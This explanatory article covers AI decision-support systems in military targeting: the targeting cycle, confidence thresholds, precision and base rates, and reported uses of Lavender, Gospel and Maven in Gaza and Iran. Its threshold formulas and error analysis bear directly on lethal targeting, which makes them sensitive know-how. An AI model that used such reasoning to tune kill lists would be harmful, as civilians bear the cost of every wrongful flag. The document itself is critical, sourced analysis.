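# Confidence Thresholds, Rules of Engagement and Institutional Practice in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

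## How a proposed target becomes a strike

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to it, and decide whether to go ahead. Computers have helped with these decisions since the 1970s, but the early programs followed decision trees written by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer programs learn patterns from large stores of images, intercepted messages and reports, and some, such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System, propose targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 a US Army corps with Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison does not measure how well either group chose targets.

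All three are decision-support systems, which analyse data and give people recommendations but do not themselves release weapons. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) define an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has switched it on. The difference matters because the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this omission rests on a mistaken belief that a person who gives the final order also retains the judgement behind it, when the software has already settled which options that person sees.

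### The targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describe the process in detail. Each divides it into six phases, and the two sets of phases match closely. The account below divides the process into nine steps because several of the most important checks fall within a single phase. Both manuals prescribe how targeting should be done, and a force at war may depart from them.

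The cycle starts when political leaders and senior commanders decide what the campaign is for and what kinds of thing it may attack. NATO's governing council approves broad "target sets", and the commander of the operation turns them into written guidance. Commanders also begin to fill the no-strike list at this stage, which registers places, such as hospitals, that law or policy protects. Software can simulate courses of action at this level, but it plays no part in setting the aims.

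The next step is the search, in which intelligence staff decide where to point satellites, drones and listening equipment, and someone then reviews what they collect. Software has changed this review the most. Wood and colleagues describe vision models that pick out vehicles and structures in imagery, and language models that sift intercepted calls and social-media posts. They class this as intelligence processing, separate from target nomination, in which the software also recommends what to attack.

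A search produces candidates, which are people, buildings or objects that the system or an analyst has proposed as targets but nobody has yet approved. NATO keeps candidates on a separate list while analysts write up what each one is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example, the software gives the analyst a ranked list with a confidence score, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. The confidence score is a measure of how strongly the data on a candidate match the system's model of a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, gives an example in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* of an output that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and advises a strike with long-range artillery. This output combines an identification, an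 assessment of danger and a plan of attack, which different people used to produce separately.

During identification, people are supposed to re-examine the candidate target. In NATO's usage, positive identification covers a target's function and location, and should give reasonable certainty that it is a valid military objective. How much certainty the law requires is disputed. Location is usually easier to establish than function. A building's function often cannot be observed from outside, and the U.S. Air Force concedes that working it out can take "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning". American practice adds vetting, in which the wider intelligence community checks the evidence behind a candidate. Software can compare the candidate with thousands of earlier examples, but the intelligence staff are responsible for the identification.

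Staff then make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. Certified analysts base it on the target's surroundings and the weapon, angle and time of the strike, and they adjust the strike to lower the figure. Software has long done the modelling, but newer systems do it faster. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system returns a plan with a larger bomb and a revised estimate. NATO treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

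Legal review runs alongside all this, though it bites hardest before approval. Military lawyers test the proposed strike against three duties:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects, though civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
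- Precaution: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must call the attack off if the target proves not to be military.

Lawyers advise commanders, who make the decision. A program may supply facts for their judgements, but in the ICRC's view humans must make those judgements, and a person who relies on a single output to decide that something is a lawful target has probably not met the duty to weigh the available information.

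Approval of a planned strike has two stages. First, a board under the commander validates the candidate by confirming that it fits the campaign's aims, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources are credible. The candidate then joins a stored list of targets, often called a target bank. Later, the commander picks targets from the bank and ranks them by priority. In NATO, that second list is a formal order to attack. The commander can delegate the authority to approve a strike, taking into account the type of target and the expected civilian harm. Software may draft and rank the options. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could cut tasks that take hours or days to seconds. His first claim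 would be true even if the commander had only glanced at the file.

Aircrews, drone operators or gunners carry out the strike. They may receive orders that software has formatted and sent, but they have their own duty to stop the attack if they see that the facts have changed.

The last step is assessment, in which intelligence staff compare the results of the strike with what the planners predicted. The U.S. Air Force normally produces a first report within a day of receiving the information. NATO also requires a way of tracking civilian casualties. But surveillance aircraft are scarce, and the Air Force lets commanders rely on "estimated" damage, calculated from the weapon's known reliability and accuracy, when they cannot wait for observation. Such an estimate may be adequate for deciding whether to strike a runway again, but it cannot show whether a target was correctly identified or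 how many people were inside a building, so an error at an early step can pass through the whole cycle undetected.

### Planned strikes and fleeting targets

How long this process takes depends on when the target appears. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan, which for American air operations means 72 to 96 hours ahead. Each day's flights follow a written order, and about five orders are in progress at any time: one under assessment, one being flown and three at different stages of preparation. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for the plan, and it may have to be finished in minutes.

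According to the U.S. Air Force, the steps are the same in substance and differ only in timing. Officers use a shorter list of names for them (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and the fourth, "target", covers most of the work a validation board would otherwise do over days. In this step, staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain approval. They do these tasks in parallel to save time. The air commander can also delegate approval to a more junior officer, the one running current operations.

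The same manual gives reasons to think that more than the timing changes. Planners have less time to consider fuses and the direction of attack, and nearby aircraft may carry the wrong bomb. Commanders should weigh risks, including harm to civilians and fire on their own side, against the consequences of letting the target escape. The ICRC points out that armies have themselves recognised "tactical patience", the deliberate slowing of a decision, as a way to reduce civilian deaths.

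The type of target, such as a building or a vehicle, does not determine whether a strike is planned or fast. Staff may watch a house for weeks under a standing plan that takes effect only when a certain person walks in. Even a target prepared long in advance may not have been checked recently. A building's occupants can change while it is in the target bank, which is why the Air Force wants validation to continue until the attack. The gap between planned and fast strikes may also shrink. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that decision-support software gives the US military a reason to revisit the 72-hour planning cycle.

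### Three controls on one building

Checks at several points in this sequence can stop a strike. They fall into three groups, and disagreements about AI in targeting are often about which group matters most.

The confidence threshold is the score above which the system passes a candidate on for review or action. Somebody chooses this score and can change it without altering the rest of the software.

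Rules of engagement are orders that set when, against whom and on whose authority a force may attack. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. They may specify, for example, which weapons are allowed, which classes of target need a senior officer's approval, and who must approve a strike likely to cause high civilian harm. Some forces set this last rule as a civilian-casualty limit, which is the number of expected civilian deaths that an officer of a given rank may accept in one strike without a superior's approval. A strike under the limit can still be unlawful, and NATO requires the commander to decide whether the expected harm is excessive for that particular target even when it falls within an approved level.

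Institutional practice covers everything that determines how well people review proposed targets: how many reviewers there are, how much time and training they have, the state of their databases, and whether they must corroborate the system's output with independent evidence. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges problems in several of these areas. Its operations centres' peacetime staff may be too small for combat. In the 2011 Libya campaign, one support centre produced about three-quarters of the air command's targets and a similar share of its collateral damage estimates. Different versions of the main target database have failed to work together, so staff in some regions improvised ways to move data between them. Inconsistent target numbering can also lead to strikes on the wrong thing.

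To illustrate how the controls work, this section uses a hypothetical two-storey building at the edge of a town, with a repair shop below and three flats above. Pickup trucks stop there on days when a militia fires rockets from nearby fields, and two phones used by the militia have connected from the same street. The system gives the building a score of 82 out of 100 as a rocket store.

The building enters the analysts' queue if the threshold is 80, but at 85 it is dropped before any analyst sees it. The higher threshold would spare this building, but it would also spare a real rocket store with the same score. Neither threshold accounts for how many people are in the flats upstairs, because the score concerns only what the building is used for.

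Suppose the target passes and the strike is estimated to kill seven civilians. If the officer on duty may accept up to five civilian deaths, she has to ask a general for approval, use a smaller weapon, wait until the flats are likely to be empty, or drop the target. If she may accept fifteen, the casualty limit gives her no reason to do any of these things, but the duty of precaution still does.

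If the analyst has an afternoon and an instruction to find a second source, he pulls last week's imagery and sees the trucks being jacked up. The militia's drivers get their tyres changed there, like everyone else in town. He may also find that another database lists a clinic at the same address under a different number. With only three minutes, he confirms that the coordinates match the roof and passes the file on.

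The controls also affect one another. If four analysts work an eight-hour shift and 40 candidates clear the threshold, each candidate gets 48 minutes of an analyst's time. If a lower threshold lets 400 through, each gets less than five. Lowering the threshold therefore changes the quality of review, even though the review procedure stays the same. The casualty limit applies to estimated deaths, and the estimate depends on the last count of who lives at the target. If two displaced families have moved in since that count, an officer can comply with a strict limit and still kill three times the number it allows.

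Suppose the bomb kills eleven people and there were never any rockets. The threshold let a weak candidate through, the limit allowed an officer to accept seven deaths on her own authority, and the review missed the tyres. Any one of these controls could have stopped the strike, so all three count as causes under the usual test of whether the harm would have happened otherwise. But their remedies differ. The threshold would need a higher number in the software, the limit a stricter order, and the review more analysts with more time.

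A single strike is therefore poor evidence of what any one control does. Better evidence would come from comparing many strikes before and after one control changed while the other two stayed the same, or from a log of each strike's score, threshold, estimate, limit in force and review time. Some of this material should exist, because NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, but few outsiders will see it. The standing American rules of engagement are classified, and other restrictions on targets are scattered across daily instructions and amendments to orders. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed the public evidence on the United States, Ukraine and Gaza, found it difficult without privileged access to identify exactly what part software played in any particular use of force.

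## How the systems find and rank candidates, and what a threshold does

Lavender reportedly scores people, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and the Maven Smart System finds objects in imagery and ranks the weapons that could hit them. The Pentagon has shown Maven in public demonstrations and the Israeli military has described Gospel and Lavender in outline, but most of the detail about the two Israeli systems comes from anonymous sources.

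### Lavender: scoring people

The news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces their investigation. According to the officers, the program uses mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes the same kind of score, citing three people familiar with the systems. Some of them may also have spoken to +972, so the two accounts may not be independent.

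Engineers call the inputs to such a score "features", meaning facts about a person that a program can record and compare. The best-known list comes from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel, then head of the Israeli signals-intelligence unit 8200, wrote under a pen name. Sariel describes a "target machine" that raises a person's rating for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. He expects people to choose the first features and the machine to find more by itself, out of "hundreds and thousands". The book never names Lavender, but the Washington Post's sources said Lavender used the same features, as well as whether the person's name appeared in Hamas files.

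Human Rights Watch reconstructed the learning method from a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI. The officer described positive-unlabelled learning, in which the program has a list of known members of a group and a much larger set of people nobody has labelled either way. It looks for what the known members have in common and scores everyone else by how much of it they share. An ordinary classifier instead learns from labelled examples of both kinds, such as photographs marked "tank" and "not a tank". A trade-press report of the talk, Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, describes the people on the starting list as "previously incriminated people". The officer said the search took seconds, whereas it had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. In footage that +972 and Local Call obtained,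 he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of this. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. The IDF went further in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it used any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

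That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which a serving officer told a conference that his unit had built and was operating a system that used a list of known dangerous people to find others. Human Rights Watch believes this system was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. There is therefore good evidence that Unit 8200 had software for ranking people by their likeness to known militants. The evidence that Lavender was that software is mainly anonymous testimony, as Wood and colleagues also note. The feature weights and threshold values remain unknown outside the Israeli military, and the only reported error rate comes from the same anonymous officers.

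### Gospel: proposing structures

The IDF first used Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, in operations in 2021. The IDF describes it as a tool that combines large, separate datasets and suggests physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation" for an analyst to research. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies, likewise describes Gospel as identifying fixed targets and Lavender as profiling people. It also lists Fire Factory, which helped to plan air strikes in 2021.

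Israel turned to these systems because it was short of targets. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that in earlier conflicts the Israeli air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. In 2019 Israel announced a directorate to build up a target bank in advance. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. That figure does not show how many of the 100 were correct.

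The Washington Post's sources describe Gospel as an umbrella system for hundreds of algorithms, each trained for a narrow task. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging above a buried rocket. Others looked for small changes in farmland over years of imagery or analyzed intercepted messages. Their estimates fed into Gospel, where analysts could query them and get the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other objects. A former military leader said the tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

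Because Gospel combines many programs, it has no single error rate. A fabric detector and a language model fail in different ways, and an internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. The combination also made errors harder to trace. An analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones.

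It is unclear how Gospel ranks its proposals. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but says less information is available than for Lavender. Citing media reports, the organisation says Gospel's outputs include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings whose destruction is meant to shock the population. A family home is listed because of who lives there, so an error about a person can lead Gospel to propose the wrong building.

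The scale of Gospel's contribution is uncertain too. The Post reads an IDF press release of 2 November 2023 as crediting Gospel with helping to bomb 12,000 targets. The Times of Israel, citing an IDF announcement from early in the ground offensive, gives 12,000 as the total number of targets struck by then. It says the military's targets centre, which used AI and automated tools, had identified some 1,200 new targets during the offensive. The 1,200 figure is the safer measure of what the centre added in that period, though it also includes the work of hundreds of soldiers.

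### Maven: detecting objects and joining data

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. It produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. The fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources, including satellite and drone imagery, radar and signals intelligence. Before Maven, analysts might have carried printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, said his people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

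Maven's computer-vision models mark possible targets in live imagery with a yellow box. Models of this kind usually attach a confidence score to each object, and someone sets the threshold below which no box appears, though CSIS gives no such values for Maven. A user can then select a detected object, and the software lists the weapons in the area and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This ranking assumes that the object was identified correctly, so the software ranks weapons for a lorry mislabelled as a missile launcher just as it would for a real launcher.

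In the 2026 campaign against Iran, Maven apparently helped to rank targets as well. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. OODA Loop, a technology news site, carries a similar account from three people familiar with the system. Neither account explains why one target ranked above another. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* stresses that Maven is a platform that hosts many tools, some from other suppliers, for tasks ranging from tracking vehicles to estimating civilian harm. Testing one tool therefore does not establish how well the whole platform works.

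Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, were added later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency for imagery intelligence, told Manson that they can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency said the models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision; neither figure measures correctness.

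The model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Scientific American says that its job at the Pentagon is to summarise information and that it "can't pull a trigger". But a summary can omit doubt that an analyst expressed in the original report, and if the model describes a site in words as "high priority", staff have no number to check against results. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, report that a Marine colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven. CSIS found it unclear which model would replace Claude. Language models make different mistakes, so tests on one would not show how well its successor performs.

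### What a threshold does to the list

Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and Unit 8200's software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. One person familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that someone who intercepts a thousand conversations a day does not want to hear about "every watermelon in Gaza". The difficulty comes from the base rate, the share of a population that has the property of interest. Conversations about bombs are much rarer than conversations about fruit, so most alerts on the word will be false positives, cases that the system flags wrongly.

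The same thing happens when a system scores people. Suppose that an army scores 500,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters, a base rate of 4%. The army tries two thresholds and, unlike any real army, knows the truth about everyone. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Names added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
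| Others wrongly flagged | 960 | 7,200 | 6,240 |
| Total flagged | 10,960 | 23,200 | 12,240 |
| Precision | 91% | 69% | 49% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. At the higher threshold it is 10,000 out of 10,960, or 91%, but the system misses half of all the fighters. At the lower threshold the system finds 6,000 more fighters but also flags 6,240 more people who are not fighters, so slightly fewer than half of the people added to the list are fighters.

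The longer list's average precision of 69% obscures this because it combines the new names with the more accurate original ones. The average matters little to an army that has already worked through the first 10,960 names, because the next names it takes up are the 12,240 new ones, whose precision is 49%. An audit of the original list does not measure that precision, since none of the new names were on it. The 49% is also an average. If the scores rank people in roughly the right order, precision is higher than 49% for names just below the old threshold and lower for names just above the new one.

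Few of the non-fighters have to be misjudged for this to happen. At the higher threshold the system wrongly flags 0.2% of the 480,000 people who are not fighters, and at the lower one 1.5%. Both rates look tiny, but the group is 24 times as large as the group of fighters. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters that the system finds and *f* the share of non-fighters that it wrongly flags, then

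precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision therefore depends on the population as well as the software. If the army uses the same program in a region where only 1% of people are fighters, with the same higher threshold and the same *s* and *f*, it will flag 2,500 fighters and 990 others out of 500,000 people. Precision falls from 91% to 72%.

### Where to set it

A score is useful for choosing a threshold only if someone knows what it means. The building in the previous section scored 82 out of 100 as a rocket store. That is an 82% probability only if about 82% of buildings with that score turn out to be rocket stores. Scores that match actual frequencies in this way are called calibrated. A system can rank candidates well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every score would leave the order unchanged. A program that gave each of the 500,000 people a score of 4% would be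 perfectly calibrated but would not help find anyone.

With calibrated scores, the right threshold follows from how much the user values each outcome. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is a fighter, *B* the benefit of flagging a real one and *C* the cost of flagging someone who is not, both measured against leaving the person alone. On average, flagging the candidate gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth doing when the gain is larger, which rearranges to

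*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. At three to one it is 0.75, and at one to one it is 0.5. Data about the enemy cannot determine the ratio, because it is the number of missed fighters the user would accept to spare one person who is not a fighter. An engineer who sets the threshold to 0.75 has chosen a ratio of three to one, perhaps without having considered it.

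The formula also shows why judging a change by its average can mislead. At a weighting of two to one, the invented army's first list is worth 10,000 − 2 × 960, or 8,080 units. The names added by the lower threshold are worth 6,000 − 2 × 6,240, a loss of 6,480. The combined list is still worth 1,600 units, so an officer who looked only at the total could believe that the lower threshold was justified. As a group, the added names are worth including only if a wrong flag is considered at least slightly less serious than a missed fighter.

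The harm a wrong flag does depends on what happens next. If the flag only sends a file to an analyst who will look for independent evidence, an error wastes an hour or so of work, and a low threshold makes sense. If it leads to a bombing with little further checking, an error kills someone. A score high enough to justify the first step may be too low for the second, so the two need different thresholds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that a high threshold reduces deaths from misidentification if the system is a good one, that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and that any identification short of near-certainty needs corroboration from another kind of intelligence.

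A strike also harms other people in the building, whether or not the identification is right. If *K* is the size of that harm, the condition becomes *p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*B* + *C*). When *C* is three times *B*, bystander harm half as large as the benefit of a correct strike raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.875. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold reaches 1, and no score is high enough. A civilian-casualty limit and a confidence threshold are therefore parts of the same calculation, though different people usually set them.

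A staff may also set the threshold by quota. If a commander wants 500 names a day, the staff set the threshold wherever it yields 500, and the ratio of *C* to *B* follows from that threshold. One senior officer told +972 and Local Call that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". If his account is right, the staff set the threshold on those days by the supply of names rather than by the harm a mistake would do.

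### What breaks the calculation

The formula needs a true probability, which software for finding hidden fighters is poorly suited to provide. The first difficulty is that the training data labels only known members. Positive-unlabelled learning, which uses such data, shows how common known members are among people with a given pattern of data. To calculate the share who are members, known or unknown, someone must also estimate how many members there are in total.

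Suppose the army has a list of 5,000 known fighters, and 20% of people with a certain mix of contacts and movements are on it. If there are 20,000 fighters in all, the list covers a quarter of them, and about 80% of the people with that mix are fighters. If there are only 10,000, the list covers half, and the figure is 40%. A threshold of 0.75 would flag the whole group in the first case and none of it in the second, although the data on each person are the same. Whether these people are flagged therefore depends on an intelligence estimate of the enemy's strength.

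Even this correction assumes that the known fighters are typical of all fighters, which was probably not true in Gaza. The senior officer who spoke to +972 said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, which is why it wanted a machine to find them. A program trained mostly on data about commanders would pick out people who live and communicate like commanders, and its scores for the rank and file would be less reliable.

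Some labels in the training data may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 and Local Call that the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. He worried that the program would learn what a civil servant's phone records look like and then find more people with similar records. Another officer said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence staff. Human Rights Watch raises the same concern because Israeli military law in the West Bank bans some human rights organisations as terrorist groups.

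A broad definition does not show up as error, because any result that matches the label counts as correct. In the invented example, suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 supposed fighters on the higher-threshold list are policemen and clerks. Precision is still 91% by the army's own definition, but it falls to 73% if only people who actually fight are counted. An audit that used the army's labels would give the 91% figure.

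Outdated data can also cause a system to misidentify people and buildings. People in Gaza lose phones, sell them and lend them to relatives, and Lavender's users said it sometimes flagged a person for using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas member. RUSI attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to faulty historical data. More computing power does not solve this problem, because a program cannot detect that a fact is out of date unless it receives newer information.

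War also changes how strongly a behaviour suggests that someone is a fighter. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of fighters and 3% of other people change phones within a few months. If nothing else is known about a person, a change of phone then raises the probability that they are a fighter from the base rate of 4% to about 29%. After a few weeks of bombing, perhaps 60% of fighters and 50% of everyone else have changed phones, and a change of phone raises the probability only to about 5%. A program that kept its peacetime weights would still treat it as strong evidence and would raise the scores of half the population. Frequent changes of address must also have become much weaker evidence after 13 October 2023, when Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours.

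Regular retraining can correct some of this. Unit 8200 updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation, according to Israel Defense, and the IDF maintains that it regularly updates Lavender's database and verifies the data. But RUSI found no indication that the military was learning from its strikes in the later war, and cites +972's report that the military had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Updates help only if they include information about which earlier flags were wrong, because a system given only new phone records will repeat its mistakes.

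The last problem, which would remain even with perfect data, is that similarity to known militants does not determine a person's legal status. A militant's brother may share his phone, his address and half his contacts, but the brother remains a civilian unless he joins the fighting.

Human Rights Watch concludes that positive-unlabelled learning is not adequate for informing decisions about who is a lawful target. The difficulties above support the somewhat narrower claim that the method cannot supply the probability used in the threshold formula unless someone checks the scores against independent evidence and keeps checking as conditions change. It may still be a good way to choose which files an analyst should open first, because that requires only a rough ranking.

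### What "90% accurate" can mean

The only published figure for Lavender's performance is 90% accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas. According to +972 and Local Call's sources, the figure comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists.

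Since the sample came from people already flagged, the figure estimates precision, meaning that about nine of every ten flagged names were correct by the checkers' standard. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. The largest doubts are about what the checkers counted as correct and how they knew. If they consulted the same phone records that had produced the score, they would have tended to confirm it. Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 300 names in the sample, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way.

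The investigation first describes 90% accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but later uses that figure to infer that 10% of the people on the list were not members of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police, clerks and rescue workers, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, the share of the list outside the military wing was higher than 10%.

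Readers who see the figure without its context may interpret it in other ways, which give very different results for the invented population. If "90% accurate" means that the system classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of non-fighters correctly, it flags 18,000 fighters and 48,000 other people, a precision of 27%. If it means that 90% of all 500,000 classifications are right, a program that flagged nobody would do better, because 96% of the people are not fighters. By that measure, the two thresholds in the table both score about 97.8%, even though the lower one wrongly flags more than seven times as many people.

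A list with 90% precision could include some people who are almost certainly fighters and others who are no more than 50% likely to be, so the 90% figure does not apply to each person on it.

The same investigation reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak. Applying the 10 percent error rate to that total gives a reliable estimate, 3,700 people wrongly marked, only if the audited sample and the full list used the same threshold and the same definition of a Hamas operative. The officer who gave the 37,000 figure said that it "changed all the time", depending on where the army set the threshold. If the peak came after the army had lowered the threshold or widened the definition, the true number of errors could be well above 3,700.

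## The view that the system's settings and output drive the results

Some critics of military AI think its main effect is to increase the scale of targeting. They argue that a system that can propose thousands of people lets an army fight a campaign for which analysts working by hand could never have found enough targets, and that whoever sets the confidence threshold in effect chooses the victims. Most of the evidence for this comes from Gaza, and much of that comes from anonymous officers whose accounts the Israeli military disputes.

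### Why more accuracy can mean more deaths

*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) opens with a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The army's own count of targets struck had reached 15,000 by 10 November 2023, the 35th day of the war.

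Ben Daniel attributes the intention behind the bombardment to Israel's leaders, not to the software. He believes they wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could deliver, and that they could not have achieved it on this scale without AI. In his account, AI found people and places to strike, and it made a mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible.

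His argument holds even if the system is more accurate than people. In an invented example, analysts working by hand find 100 targets and get 20 wrong, while a system finds 5,000 and gets 10% wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 500. As Ben Daniel puts it, "accuracy is not the same as restraint". *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Forever Wars newsletter article on Lavender, argues more bluntly that militarised AI is for scale, not precision. RUSI makes the milder judgement that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

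Ben Daniel also cites a precedent. He writes that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, they killed more people who were not the intended targets, because precision became an argument for using more force. That explanation is possible, but the trend alone cannot establish it, because Israel's wars also differed in their aims, length and opponents.

### What the officers said about Lavender

The main testimony comes from six officers in the Lavender investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. All six had served in the war and used AI to generate targets for assassination. The journalists identify several of them by a single letter.

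According to the officers, the army began to rely on Lavender after it widened its definition of a "human target". In earlier wars, the term meant a senior operative whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians nearby. To have a target approved, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, find his address and establish when he was home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. Staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people in the old way, so the army turned to Lavender, which it had used until then only as an auxiliary tool.

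Officers said that after the sample check, about two weeks into the war, the army essentially asked them to treat the system's output as an order. They did not have to find out why it had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence, and the check that remained took seconds. One officer said the army treated mistakes "statistically", meaning that officers relied on the machine being right often enough, even though they might not know whether it was right about a particular man.

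The original article gives some of these claims more support than others. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000 people marked. The journalists attribute the sample check to "sources", without saying how many. The claim that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it was short of targets comes from one senior officer, B., who also described superiors shouting "Bring us more targets".

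B. also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, but he did not say that it did so to get more names. A second source's complaint about Lavender's training data supports the claim that the definition was loose, but not that anyone widened it to get more names.

The Unit 8200 officer's remark in his 2023 lecture, the most official-sounding evidence about the threshold, is also weaker than it looks. In the article he speaks of the threshold "[at which to attack a target]", but the journalists added the bracketed words, so he may have meant only the score at which a name reached an analyst. B. spoke of attacking in his own words, so his statement does not have this problem.

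The officers also disagree about timing. E. said that the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Another source said that the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking software a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. E.'s account implies that most strikes on junior militants came before the army adopted the lists wholesale, while the other source's account implies that many came afterwards. The number of deaths that followed from Lavender's output therefore remains unknown.

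Even if every claim is true, the army did not use the threshold to select most of the victims. The officer A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians, usually women and children. The operative's score made the house a candidate, but the other ten died because they lived with him and because the army's civilian-casualty limit allowed it. A high score also did not guarantee that a man would be attacked. According to the officers, the army would not use an expensive guided bomb on a junior militant, so one who lived in a high-rise was less likely to be attacked than one with the same score in a low building.

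### What Gospel's output shows

In a 2023 interview that +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes at length, former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi compared 50 targets a year with 100 a day. The daily figure referred to the May 2021 operation, which lasted 11 days, so at that rate the machine can have produced only about 1,100 targets during the operation. He compared those days with "times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year", which were presumably quiet. Multiplying 100 by 365 would suggest a 730-fold increase, which nobody has reported.

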